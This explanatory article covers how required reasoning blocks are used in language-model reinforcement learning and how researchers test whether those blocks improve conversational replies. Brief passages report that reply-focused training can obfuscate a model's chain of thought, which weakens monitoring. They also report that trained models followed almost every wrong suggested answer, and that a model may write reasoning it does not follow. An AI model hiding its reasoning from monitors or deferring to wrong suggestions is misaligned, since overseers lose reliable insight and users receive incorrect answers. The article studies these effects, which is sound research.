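# Required reasoning blocks in language model training and their effect on replies

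## Templates that make a model reason before it replies

A think-then-say template is an instruction that developers give a language model during training to make it write out some reasoning between fixed markers before every reply. The training then rewards the model for how good the reply is. Researchers first developed the format for mathematics and programming, and have since applied it to conversation, where a reply can be kind or tactless, lively or dull, but is seldom simply right or wrong. It is much less clear whether the written reasoning improves conversational replies.

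### How a language model writes and learns

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in all the text so far, the user's message and its own output alike, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. If x is the prompt and the output consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole output is a product:

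p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each token depends only on the tokens before it. Everything the model has already written is part of the input to what it writes next, so it can use a number it wrote earlier.

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of ordinary text. They then fine-tune it by showing it prompts with good outputs and shifting the weights to make those outputs more probable. These examples can include reasoning. For *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), a Korean model from NAVER Cloud, each reasoning example held a prompt, a free-form chain of reasoning and a concise final response.

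In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own outputs instead of copying finished examples. A reward function scores each output, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score may come from a mechanical check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or from a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences to score replies. Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits the size of each update to keep training stable. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a simpler relative that uses less computation and compares each output's score with the scores of other outputs for the same prompt.

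### The reasoning block and the reply

Suppose a user writes: "It was my birthday yesterday and my best friend forgot. She didn't even text." A model might reply immediately: "I'm sorry, that must hurt. She may just have been busy. Why not message her and tell her how you feel?"

Under a think-then-say template, the output would begin with an opening marker, followed by reasoning such as: "They mention the text, so not getting one seems to hurt more than a missed party. Saying she was busy would sound like taking her side. I'll hold off on advice, acknowledge the hurt, and ask about the day." A closing marker would end the reasoning, and the reply would follow: "It stings that she, of all people, didn't even text. Did the rest of the day go all right?"

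The text between the markers is the reasoning block, z, and the text after it is the reply, y, which is meant for the user. The model writes both token by token, starting with the block, so its probabilities for the reply depend on the block as well as the prompt, x. They are p(y | x, z) instead of p(y | x).

The example is invented and favors the reasoning block. A model could produce the second reply without reasoning first, and it could also write this reasoning and then not follow it.

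### From worked examples to a fixed format

Models were writing out intermediate steps before the markers existed. A survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), mentions earlier work in which models wrote their intermediate computations on a "scratchpad", mostly for computer programs. The version that became popular appeared in January 2022, when Wei, Wang and colleagues put a handful of worked examples before each question in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their examples included the steps between the question and the answer, which ordinary examples leave out.

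In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only the answers, the model answered 27. When they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Worked examples more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. On single-step problems they produced very small gains or did harm, and at the time, only models with around 100 billion parameters benefited from them.

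A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step". Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. The model first wrote its reasoning, then gave its answer in response to a second prompt along the lines of "Therefore, the answer is". The reasoning and the answer were already separate, although it was the researchers' prompt, not the model, that separated them.

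Both of these methods work through the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. Other researchers had already trained models to write out intermediate steps, as Wei and colleagues note, but that required a large and costly set of written-out solutions. OpenAI took a different approach with o1, released in September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company credited large-scale reinforcement learning with teaching the model to use its chain of thought productively. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its template, a few lines long, describes a conversation in which the assistant reasons first and then answers, with each part in its own pair of tags. The template doesn't specify what the reasoning should contain.

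DeepSeek's researchers applied this template to a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, and rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The outputs grew steadily longer, though the researchers did not reward length.

The name "think-then-say" comes from *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which used a similar template to train a model for emotional support. That template puts markers around only the reasoning, and the reply follows.

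### What a think-then-say template is not

Asking a model to think step by step affects one output and doesn't change the model's weights. *Steering thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message to encourage reasoning on that turn, or "Answer directly without deliberating." to discourage it. The second phrase doesn't work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5.

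A think-then-say template is an instruction, and at the very start of training it does no more than a prompt asking the model to show its work. During training, the model produces many outputs under the template, each with a reasoning block and a reward, and by the end its way of reasoning may have changed. The textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the same distinction between prompting a model to show its work and training it to think.

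"Prompted thinking" here means a reasoning block that a model writes in response to an instruction, without having been trained to use one for the task. In "trained thinking", training on the task has shaped how the model uses the block. Findings about prompted thinking may not hold for trained thinking.

Many current models are also hybrid, meaning that one set of weights can run in a thinking mode or a non-thinking mode. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer Qwen first trained its largest models to reason, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The examples without reasoning contained an empty block, made up of the markers with nothing between them. To turn reasoning off, the software inserts an empty block at the start of the model's output, and the model replies directly, as it learned to do in training. The smaller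 Qwen3 models learned both modes from the larger ones, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that the inserted block is the only difference between the two modes' inputs in Qwen3.

Models also switch reasoning off in other ways. HyperCLOVA X THINK writes its reasoning in a separate turn and omits that turn in non-reasoning mode, so there is no empty block. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that the template of GLM-4.6V-Flash adds a "no think" flag to the user's message. Recent Claude models have a setting that varies the amount of reasoning with the complexity of each request, according to *Adaptive thinking*, a page from Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

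A think-then-say template is used to teach a model a habit, whereas a switch selects between habits the model already has. Markers in a model's training data do not show that it was learning to reason. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3 models only in non-thinking mode, so the markers in every output enclosed an empty block.

A reply may contain a justification ("I'm asking about the rest of your day because…"), but that text is part of y, so the user reads it and whatever scores the reply also scores the explanation. An explanation that follows the answer also cannot influence it, since no token depends on later ones. When Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer on arithmetic problems, scores were about the same as with no reasoning.

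The boundary between reasoning and reply is harder to find in free-form writing, because the first paragraph of a reply can itself contain reasoning. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran into this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* when they compared prompted reasoning with direct answers. For open-ended questions, they had to write a new prompt that asked for a plan first, and they passed only the reply to the language model that graded it.

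Finally, the effect of reasoning can be confused with the effect of length. Every extra token means another run of the model, so a reasoning block adds computation as well as words, and the computation might help whatever the words are. Wei and colleagues tested this by having models replace the reasoning steps with dots, one for each character of the equation that the problem required. The models did no better than when they answered directly. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler text either. Some newer models solve a few more mathematics problems after filler text, but they solve far more with real reasoning. To attribute an improvement to reasoning, an experiment therefore has to rule out at least the effect of the extra computation.

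### Written out is not the same as shown

People call reasoning "visible" both when it exists as text and when the user can see it, but models often write reasoning that users can't see. When OpenAI released o1, it decided not to show users the raw chains of thought. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Willison quotes this explanation and objects to it in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). On Claude 5 and later models, thinking is on by default but its text is hidden unless a developer asks for a summary, according to Anthropic's documentation.

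The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that reasoning traces are just text that a model writes between markers before its final answer, and that they are visible in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hiding this text from the user does not change the reply, because the text remains in the model's input. Whoever runs the product decides who may read the text that a think-then-say template requires the model to write.

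### Why the benefit has to be shown

The purpose of a reasoning block is easy to see in arithmetic. In the apple problem, the answer, 9, depends on an intermediate result, 3. A model that must answer immediately has to do both steps before its first token, while a model that reasons first can write down the 3 and use it to get the 9.

Sprague and colleagues examined how far this advantage extends beyond arithmetic. They gathered 1,218 comparisons between prompted reasoning and direct answers from 110 papers. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation tasks, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without. In their own experiments with MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. They also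 split the work on mathematics and logic problems into making a plan and carrying it out. In many cases, having the plan accounted for little of the improvement, and most of it came from carrying out the steps.

A reply about a forgotten birthday has no steps to trace in this sense. The invented block above discusses the missing text message, but that detail was already in the model's input, and the block calculates nothing that the reply needs. Sprague and colleagues found a mild improvement when they had models plan their free-form replies.

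Qwen3 shows a similar pattern, though it was trained to reason. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the largest model scores 85.7 on the 2024 AIME in thinking mode and 40.1 in non-thinking mode. On Arena-Hard, a test of preferences on general topics, it scores 95.6 with thinking and 96.1 without. Thinking mode scores higher on a creative writing benchmark, 84.6 to 80.4. But the two modes used different sampling settings, so the small gaps on these last two benchmarks are weak evidence in either direction.

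There are still reasons to expect a reasoning block to help. The first few words of a reply commit it to a tone, and a model that has already written a plan can use it when choosing those words. Wang and colleagues had this kind of benefit in mind when they wanted the block to cover the user's emotional state and the likely effect of the model's words. Also, the 2024 comparisons covered only prompted thinking, and Sprague and colleagues themselves suggested that models with more fine-tuning for reasoning might do better outside mathematics.

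This is a reasonable hypothesis, but still only a hypothesis. In the apple problem, readers can see from the 3 what the block contributed. The birthday reply has no such number, so the only way to find out what the block contributed is to train otherwise identical models with and without it and compare their replies.

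## How a reward on the reply trains the reasoning before it

Most think-then-say training scores only the reply. The score comes from a reward model or from a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and rates how the reply made that user feel. The training algorithm uses that score to adjust both the reasoning block and the reply. The block can improve without its own score because some blocks lead to better replies than others.

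### The objective and its gradient

Without a block, training looks for the weights that maximize the average reward, r(x, y), over prompts x and the replies y that the model writes:

maximize E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from p(y | x)

E stands for the average, or expected value. With a block, the model writes z before it writes y:

maximize E[r(x, y)], with z drawn from p(z | x), then y drawn from p(y | x, z)

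In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained chat models on both objectives. Their reward model scores only the reply, so the reasoning block affects the reward only by changing which replies the model is likely to write.

For a single prompt, the expected reward with a block is a sum over every possible block and reply:

J = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z) × r(x, y)

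To increase J, the algorithm needs its gradient, ∇J, which gives the direction in which to nudge each weight. The reward of a given reply doesn't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change. For any probability p, ∇p = p × ∇log p, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The gradient therefore splits in two:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) × ( ∇log p(z | x) + ∇log p(y | x, z) ) ]

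The reward multiplies both terms in the formula. The term with p(z | x) makes the block more likely, and the term with p(y | x, z) makes the reply more likely after that block. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from this formula and calls the first term the "reasoning term".

The reasoning term depends on the reward only through V(z), the average reward of the replies that follow block z. A nonsensical block can therefore score higher than a perceptive one if the replies that follow it earn more reward on average. Only differences in V(z) between blocks affect the average gradient. Subtracting the same number from every reward leaves it unchanged, because the probabilities of all the blocks must add up to 1.

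### Two thoughts, one reward

Suppose the model can have only two thoughts about the forgotten birthday. Thought A, "acknowledge the hurt", leads to a good reply with probability 0.8. Thought B, "suggest a solution", does so with probability 0.3. A good reply earns 1 and a bad one earns 0. If the model chooses each thought half the time, its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

The model's choice depends on scores called logits, which software converts into probabilities. If d is the logit of A minus the logit of B, the probability of A is q = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), which is 0.5 when d is 0. The expected reward is 0.3 + 0.5q. Raising d increases q at a rate of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 when q is 0.5, so the gradient of the expected reward with respect to d is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. One step of size 1 would raise q to about 0.53 and the expected reward to about 0.57, making the model more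 likely to produce the better thought, A, even though nobody scored the thought itself.

The model also learns to write better replies after each thought. If a separate logit controls the chance of a good reply after each thought, the gradient for that logit is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08 after A and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105 after B. Replies after B therefore improve faster at first, and the gap in the chance of a good reply narrows. If the model eventually replies well after either thought, the choice of thought no longer affects the reward. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning has improved, since most of the gain may come from better replies after the same thoughts.

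Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, estimated how much each of four roles contributed to the gain from training in search agents, models that look up information to answer factual questions. The roles were reasoning, deciding whether to search, writing queries and giving the final answer. Selvendran tested all 16 ways of dividing them between a trained agent and its untrained predecessor within a run. In larger models, and in those that already formatted their answers well, more of the gain came from the final answer and less from the reasoning. In smaller base models, the gain depended on the reasoning and the search decisions improving together.

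If both thoughts led to good replies equally often, the gradient on d would be zero, and the reward would favor neither thought. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, though, so a few lucky replies could still push d one way or the other, and the content of the block could drift.

Content can also change because it happens to accompany something useful. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For any trait that can be read off the text, it gives the change in the trait's average level, T, after a training step:

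ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is the amount of the trait in an output, and ω is the output's new probability divided by its old one. A trait spreads if training makes the outputs that have it more likely, whatever the reason. If blocks containing thought A also happened to be longer or more formal, length and formality would increase along with A, even if neither improved the reply.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in tests. Following suggestions is a property of the answers, but the equation applies equally to properties of a reasoning block. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science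 of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training pressure on replies can also change the reasoning text, because the same weights produce both.

Some training recipes slow these changes. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* slightly penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model across its whole output, including the reasoning block. But the researchers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the text could still change a lot over a full run.

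### Comparing outputs within a group

In practice the algorithm doesn't know that the thoughts are worth 0.8 and 0.3. It has only a few sampled outputs and their rewards. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage relative to the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes an output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Here is a possible group of four from the birthday example, with an average reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43:

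| Output | Thought | Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | good | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 | A | good | 1 | +0.58 |
| 3 | B | good | 1 | +0.58 |
| 4 | B | bad | 0 | −1.73 |

Each advantage applies to every token in its output, in both the reasoning block and the reply. The advantages for thought A add up to 1.15 and those for B to −1.15, so training on the whole group favors A, although output 3 alone makes B more likely. If output 2 had also been bad, each thought would have had one success and one failure, and training would have favored neither. If all four rewards had been equal, the model would have learned nothing from the group.

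Chance matters less in a larger group, and DeepSeek's researchers sampled 16 outputs for each question. The formula also gives more weight to rare successes. A single good reply among four would have an advantage of +1.73, three times that of each good reply in the table. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) suggests that this weighting may help explain thinking leakage, in which training a hybrid model in non-thinking mode brings back thinking-mode behavior.

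### What a format reward can enforce

A reward on the reply does not require the model to write a reasoning block. Developers therefore often add a format reward, which depends only on whether the output uses the markers correctly.

In *RLVER*, Wang and colleagues give zero reward to any output with the wrong tags, however good the reply is. *DeepSeek-R1* instead adds a format score to the accuracy score, with equal weight. If each is worth 1, a correct answer without tags still receives 1, the same as a wrong answer with them.

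The choice between a gate and an added term matters most early in training. When every reply in a group earns zero, a gate leaves the model with nothing to learn from, while an added term can still teach it to use the tags. Once every output has the right tags, neither form affects GRPO's advantages, because the gate multiplies each reward by 1 and the added term raises each reward and the group average by the same amount.

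Both forms can enforce tags but not useful content. A block that contained only "I should reply now" would pass. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately left the content open to see how the reasoning would develop by itself. The reasoning of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

For the later DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning block that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. On general prompts, DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored harmlessness on both the reasoning and the summary. Developers can therefore reward the block's content directly, but this may make the reasoning less useful for the reply.

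Another way to discourage empty reasoning is to compare each block with an empty one. In *Native Reasoning Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded blocks that made a reference answer more probable. They found that one simple version of this reward, the average probability of the answer's tokens, can favor trivial blocks because many tokens are easy to predict without reasoning. Their own method also calculates the reward with an empty block and subtracts it, so a block that does no better gets no reward.

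Ordinary GRPO under a think-then-say template doesn't compare replies written with a reasoning block to replies written without one, because every output in the group contains a block. The model learns which blocks work better than others, but not whether it would have replied better without one. The method in *Native Reasoning Models* needs a reference answer, but there is no single correct reply to, for example, someone whose friend forgot their birthday.

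### Wider exploration and noisier credit

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model happens to try. A reasoning block might help here, because it turns the distribution of replies into a mixture:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

If the model samples different thoughts, it also samples different strategies. One block might lead to a question about the rest of the day, another to a joke, and a third to advice about the friend. Without blocks, the model might begin nearly every reply with "I'm sorry" and vary little except the wording. Wang and colleagues report that their *RLVER* models learned faster with a block, which is consistent with this explanation but also with others.

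A direct model could in principle have every strategy the mixture has, since it could assign the same probabilities to the same replies. Any advantage of the mixture would have to come from making good strategies easier to find, and it would disappear if the model wrote much the same thought every time.

However, a block makes it harder to tell what earned the reward. In the two-thought example, the variance of the reward is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The choice of thought accounts for 0.0625 of that. The other 0.185, about three quarters, comes from whether the reply after a given thought happened to turn out well, so it carries no information about which thought was better.

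Length adds to the problem. If the model writes a 300-token block before a 50-token reply, the same reward trains 350 tokens instead of 50. Only one sentence in the block may have led to the correct reply, but the others get the same credit. Errors can get credit too. If a model miscounts the apples as 7 in its block but still answers correctly, the reward reinforces both the mistake and the jump from the mistake to the answer. Zhou and colleagues warn of a similar mismatch in earlier methods that trained models toward the correct answer even when the reasoning before it was bad.

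Zhou and colleagues' own method removes one source of noise. The model writes the block but not the answer, and the reward is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after that block. In the two-thought example, thought A would get 0.8 every time instead of sometimes 1 and sometimes 0. They prove that when only one answer is correct, the average gradient stays the same and the gradient's variance never increases.

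Chat has no such reference answer, but training could sample several replies after each block and average their rewards. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) does this for latent thoughts, which the model doesn't write out as text, and gives each thought its own advantage based on several answers. For written blocks, sampling four replies per block would cut the 0.185 in the example to about 0.046, but would require generating four times as many replies.

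### When a thought is worth having

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study why a model would learn to think if it had the choice. Their "thought MDP" adds thought states and thought actions to a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards along the way. A thought action changes the agent's thought state, but it earns no reward and has no effect on the outside world. It also takes time, and each step of delay multiplies the value of later rewards by a discount factor γ, which is below 1.

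Hanna and Corrado first show that the best possible agent never thinks, because it could immediately do whatever it would do after thinking and get the reward sooner. But an agent that is still learning may benefit from thinking. They prove that if an improvement step makes the agent switch from acting to thinking, the agent must already expect more reward in the thought state that thinking leads to.

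Suppose a reply earns an average reward of 0.3 when the agent replies immediately and 0.8 when it thinks first, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Thinking first is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is more than 0.3, so the agent learns to do it. The agent wouldn't learn to think first if immediate replies earned 0.75.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten positions and a goal at one end. The agent initially walks away from the goal in one thought state and toward it in the other. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch to the better thought state and then walk. After four rounds it no longer thinks when it is close to the goal, and after ten it has stopped thinking altogether.

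A language model under a think-then-say template differs in two ways. The format reward penalizes the model for skipping the block, so thinking can continue after it has stopped being useful. The model also can't always do immediately what it can do after reasoning, as in the apple problem. Hanna and Corrado asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers. None got more than 7.2% of the sums right when answering directly. When they inserted the partial sums into the prompt, accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1%. The inserted sums were correct and left only one addition to do, so the test shows that good intermediate steps help, but not that the models would have produced them.

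The theory also gives a condition under which thinking makes exploration easier. In tasks where the only reward is for reaching a goal, let p₀ be a lower bound on the agent's chance of reaching it without a thought, p₁ the same bound after a helpful thought, and p_c a lower bound on its chance of having that thought. Thinking helps if p_c × p₁ > p₀. With p₀ = 0.01 and p₁ = 0.1, the agent needs to have the helpful thought more than 10% of the time. A template that makes the model write a block every time doesn't ensure that the block contains that thought.

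Hanna and Corrado then built a small world in which thinking should help. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid and can output three signals that have no effect on the grid. During pretraining, it imitated another agent that repeatedly announced one of two goals, the lower-right corner or the upper-left, and then walked there. It learned to associate one signal with each corner. The third signal stood for a task it had never practiced, which was to go to the lower-right corner and then to the upper-left. Reinforcement learning rewarded it only for completing that trip.

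The researchers compared four agents, with and without pretraining and with and without the ability to output signals:

| Agent | Result on the new task |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, can think | Learned much faster than the others |
| Pretrained, cannot think | Began to learn, but needed many more rounds |
| From scratch, can think | Did not learn |
| From scratch, cannot think | Did not learn |

After training, the successful agent output the signal for the lower-right corner, walked there, then output the signal for the upper-left corner and walked there. Signals fell from about 30% of its actions to about 15%, or roughly two in a 14-step trip. Even before reinforcement learning, forcing the pretrained agent to output the right signals at the right moments made it more likely to succeed.

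The pretrained agent that couldn't think found a partial substitute in its own movements, which could trigger the same behavior as a signal. After moving down two or three times in a row, it tended to keep heading for the lower-right corner. The opening words of a reply might similarly trigger behavior in a language model without a reasoning block.

In the grid, thinking helped only because pretraining had already taught the agent to walk to each corner and had linked each walk to a signal. Conversation is much less structured, but the same condition should apply. A model that can comfort people but usually gives advice might gain a lot from a reasoning block that triggers the comforting reply. A thought can't trigger that reply in a model that has never learned to comfort anyone, so training has to build the skill in the replies themselves.

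## Ways to remove the reasoning block and what each one tests

Researchers remove the reasoning block in six main ways, and each answers a different question.

| Design | What researchers compare | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted comparison | One model with no training in reasoning for the task, asked either to think first or to reply directly | Does asking for reasoning improve this model's replies? |
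| Matched ablation | Two training runs that differ only in whether the template requires a block, with each model tested in its own mode | Does training with a block produce a better model? |
| Crossed design | The same two trained models, each tested both with and without a block | Did the block help the model learn, or does it help at the moment of replying? |
| Switch test | One set of weights with thinking on, then with thinking off or an empty block | Does this model reply better when it reasons first? |
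| Dose design | One set of weights, with the reasoning stopped after different numbers of tokens | How much reasoning does the reply need? |
| Replacement | One set of weights, with other text in place of the block | Does it matter what the block says? |

Only the matched ablation and the crossed design include a model trained without the block, so only they can test a think-then-say template as a training method.

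### Prompting, switching and retraining

A prompted comparison is the easiest of the six to run, but its results may not carry over to trained thinking. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of how models recall facts, pooled models trained to think with models only prompted to do so. Thinking helped the trained models consistently. In the Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted, it improved one of the study's two measures and worsened the other. The model families also differed in size and training data, so training to think may not explain all of the difference.

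A switch test needs a model that already reasons. *AdaptThink* (2025) creates an empty block by forcing the model's first token to be the closing marker. On the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was about as accurate with an empty block as with its full reasoning. Such a result helps an operator decide whether to leave thinking on. But it doesn't show that the block was useless in training, because the model may have used the block to learn something it can now do without reasoning first.

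The exact form of the switch matters too. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on AIME problems. It solved 21.3% after an empty block and 71.6% in thinking mode. Adding the word "Okay" after the empty block raised the score from 21.3% to 55.3%, and using "Okay" without any thinking markers gave 72.7%. The reasoning examples used to train such models usually begin with "Okay", and the word had become a cue to reason. In a model whose examples began with "We need", the cue was "We". A friendly reply can easily begin with "Okay", so an empty block may not keep a chat model from reasoning.

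A matched ablation trains a second model without the reasoning block, instead of removing the block from a model trained with it. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) did this at three model sizes, for models that read several candidate solutions and then settle on an answer. The models trained without a reasoning step were only slightly less accurate, but the models with the step had largely stopped using it. Their outputs shrank quickly during training, and they often copied the placeholder text from their instructions into the block. The experiment was therefore close to comparing no block with an empty one, which was not apparent from the scores alone.

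### Separating learning from replying

Suppose researchers train two chat models, one with a block and one without, and a user simulator rates their replies out of 100. These scores are invented:

| | Tested with a block | Tested without a block |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a block | 80 | 77 |
| Trained without a block | 72 | 70 |

A matched ablation gives only two scores, 80 for the model trained with a reasoning block and 70 for the model trained without one. The 10-point difference has two possible explanations. Reasoning during training may have helped the model find better ways to reply, which it now uses whether or not it reasons first. Alternatively, the block may help only when the model writes one before replying.

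The other two scores separate these explanations. With no block at test time, the model trained with one scores 7 points higher than the model trained without one (77 to 70). Adding the block back raises the first model's score by only 3 more points, to 80, so most of the benefit came from learning. If the two crossed scores had instead been 71 for the model trained with a block and 79 for the other, the matched ablation would have shown the same 10-point difference, but 9 of those points would have come from reasoning while replying.

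If both crossed scores were 60, the 10 points could not be divided between learning and replying, because each model would be bad at the mode it had never practiced. This problem affects hybrid models less because they have seen both formats before.

*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* (2025) filled in part of such a table for social situations shown in images. It fine-tuned two models on structured reasoning, then tested them with an ordinary prompt that didn't mention the structure. Both still did better than they had before fine-tuning. Attributing the improvement to the reasoning would also require testing models fine-tuned on the same answers without it, because training on the answers alone also teaches the task.

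*Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) did the reverse, training models with an empty reasoning block and testing them in thinking mode. The models had practiced checking their work after the closing marker, and in thinking mode they also checked it inside the block.

### Shortening the block or replacing it

In a dose design, Yang and colleagues let the model write its full reasoning, then kept only the first part (10% to 60% of the tokens) and had the model answer from there. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark rose steadily with the amount kept. Keeping a percentage leaves more tokens for problems that prompted longer reasoning, whereas a fixed limit of, say, 100 tokens leaves short blocks whole and cuts long ones severely. Researchers have also used a dose design to study how models interpret "some"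 and "or".

A reasoning block that is stopped early may contain less useful reasoning than one written to be short. The first few words of the birthday block only note that the user mentioned a text message, while a model trained to write short blocks might have started with "acknowledge the hurt, no advice". A poor score when only a small part of the block is kept may therefore reflect where the block was cut rather than how short it was.

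Replacement keeps the reasoning block but changes its content. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, applied it to systems that write a passage of reasoning before drawing an image. They point out that the difference between scores with and without reasoning combines the effects of the extra tokens, the knowledge that the text recalls and the composition that it specifies. They held the image generator and random seeds fixed and replaced the passage with alternatives, including empty photographic advice of the same length, a sentence from an unrelated language model and the benchmark's description of the object. The photographic advice did not improve the images.

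For the birthday message, the replacement for the reasoning block might be filler, a block written for a different user, or just the note "the missing text hurts most". If the note worked as well as the full block, the model would need the conclusion but not the surrounding prose. Xu and colleagues point out that reasoning would still be necessary, because something had to work out the conclusion.

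### Differences that can pass for an effect of reasoning

The two arms of an ablation often differ in more than the block. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), which trained models on theory of mind, prompted the arm without thinking for only a short phrase or an option letter and gave it no format reward. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (2026) likewise forbade thinking in the prompt and dropped the format reward. The two templates in RLVER, the emotional support study, also differ in wording. These differences may matter little on a multiple-choice test, but a model told to answer "directly without anything else" may be curt with someone who is upset. To avoid this problem, researchers can use one template for both arms, change only the request for a block, and keep an equivalent format reward in each.

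Token limits are a second source of unfairness. *TongSearch-QR* (2025), which trained models to rewrite search queries, set a 1,000-token limit specifically for its thinking arm and found no improvement from thinking. A tight shared limit can distort the comparison in the other direction. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it on a set of competition problems with a 700-token limit. Researchers can compare the quality of replies by giving both arms the same reply limit, separate from any limit on the block, or compare value for money by limiting the total.

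When a model reaches its token limit inside its reasoning block, it never writes a reply, and most scoring counts that as a wrong answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) discouraged a small reasoning model from writing words such as "wait" and "hmm". The model's accuracy hardly changed, but failures attributed to excessive reflection and cut-off responses fell from 86% to 37%. Researchers should report how often each arm of an experiment hits the limit. They can also close the block at the limit and let the model reply, so that there is a reply to score.

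A judge model that scores long replies higher can bias the comparison, because reasoning may change a reply's length as well as its quality. Researchers can report the average length in each arm and compare replies of similar length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, go further and reject any behavioral measure that correlates with output length. Researchers should also hide the block from the judge, which may otherwise score a reply higher because the reasoning before it is thoughtful. Xu and colleagues hid the block, but their judge still found a larger gap than human annotators did. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge scored images based on the benchmark's description 0.24 points higher than those based on the model's own reasoning. Two human annotators, who scored a subset of 40 prompts, found a gap of 0.03 points.

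Many training recipes begin with warm-start data, examples that teach the model the format before reinforcement learning. If a stronger model wrote these examples and only the arm with reasoning blocks trains on them, that arm learns from the stronger model's replies as well as its reasoning. The other arm should receive the same examples with the reasoning blocks deleted. Bhaskar and colleagues controlled for warm-start data in their experiments on chat.

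Finally, two runs of the same recipe can differ by more than the effect under study. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had been trying to interpret. They estimate the number of runs, n, that each arm needs as:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

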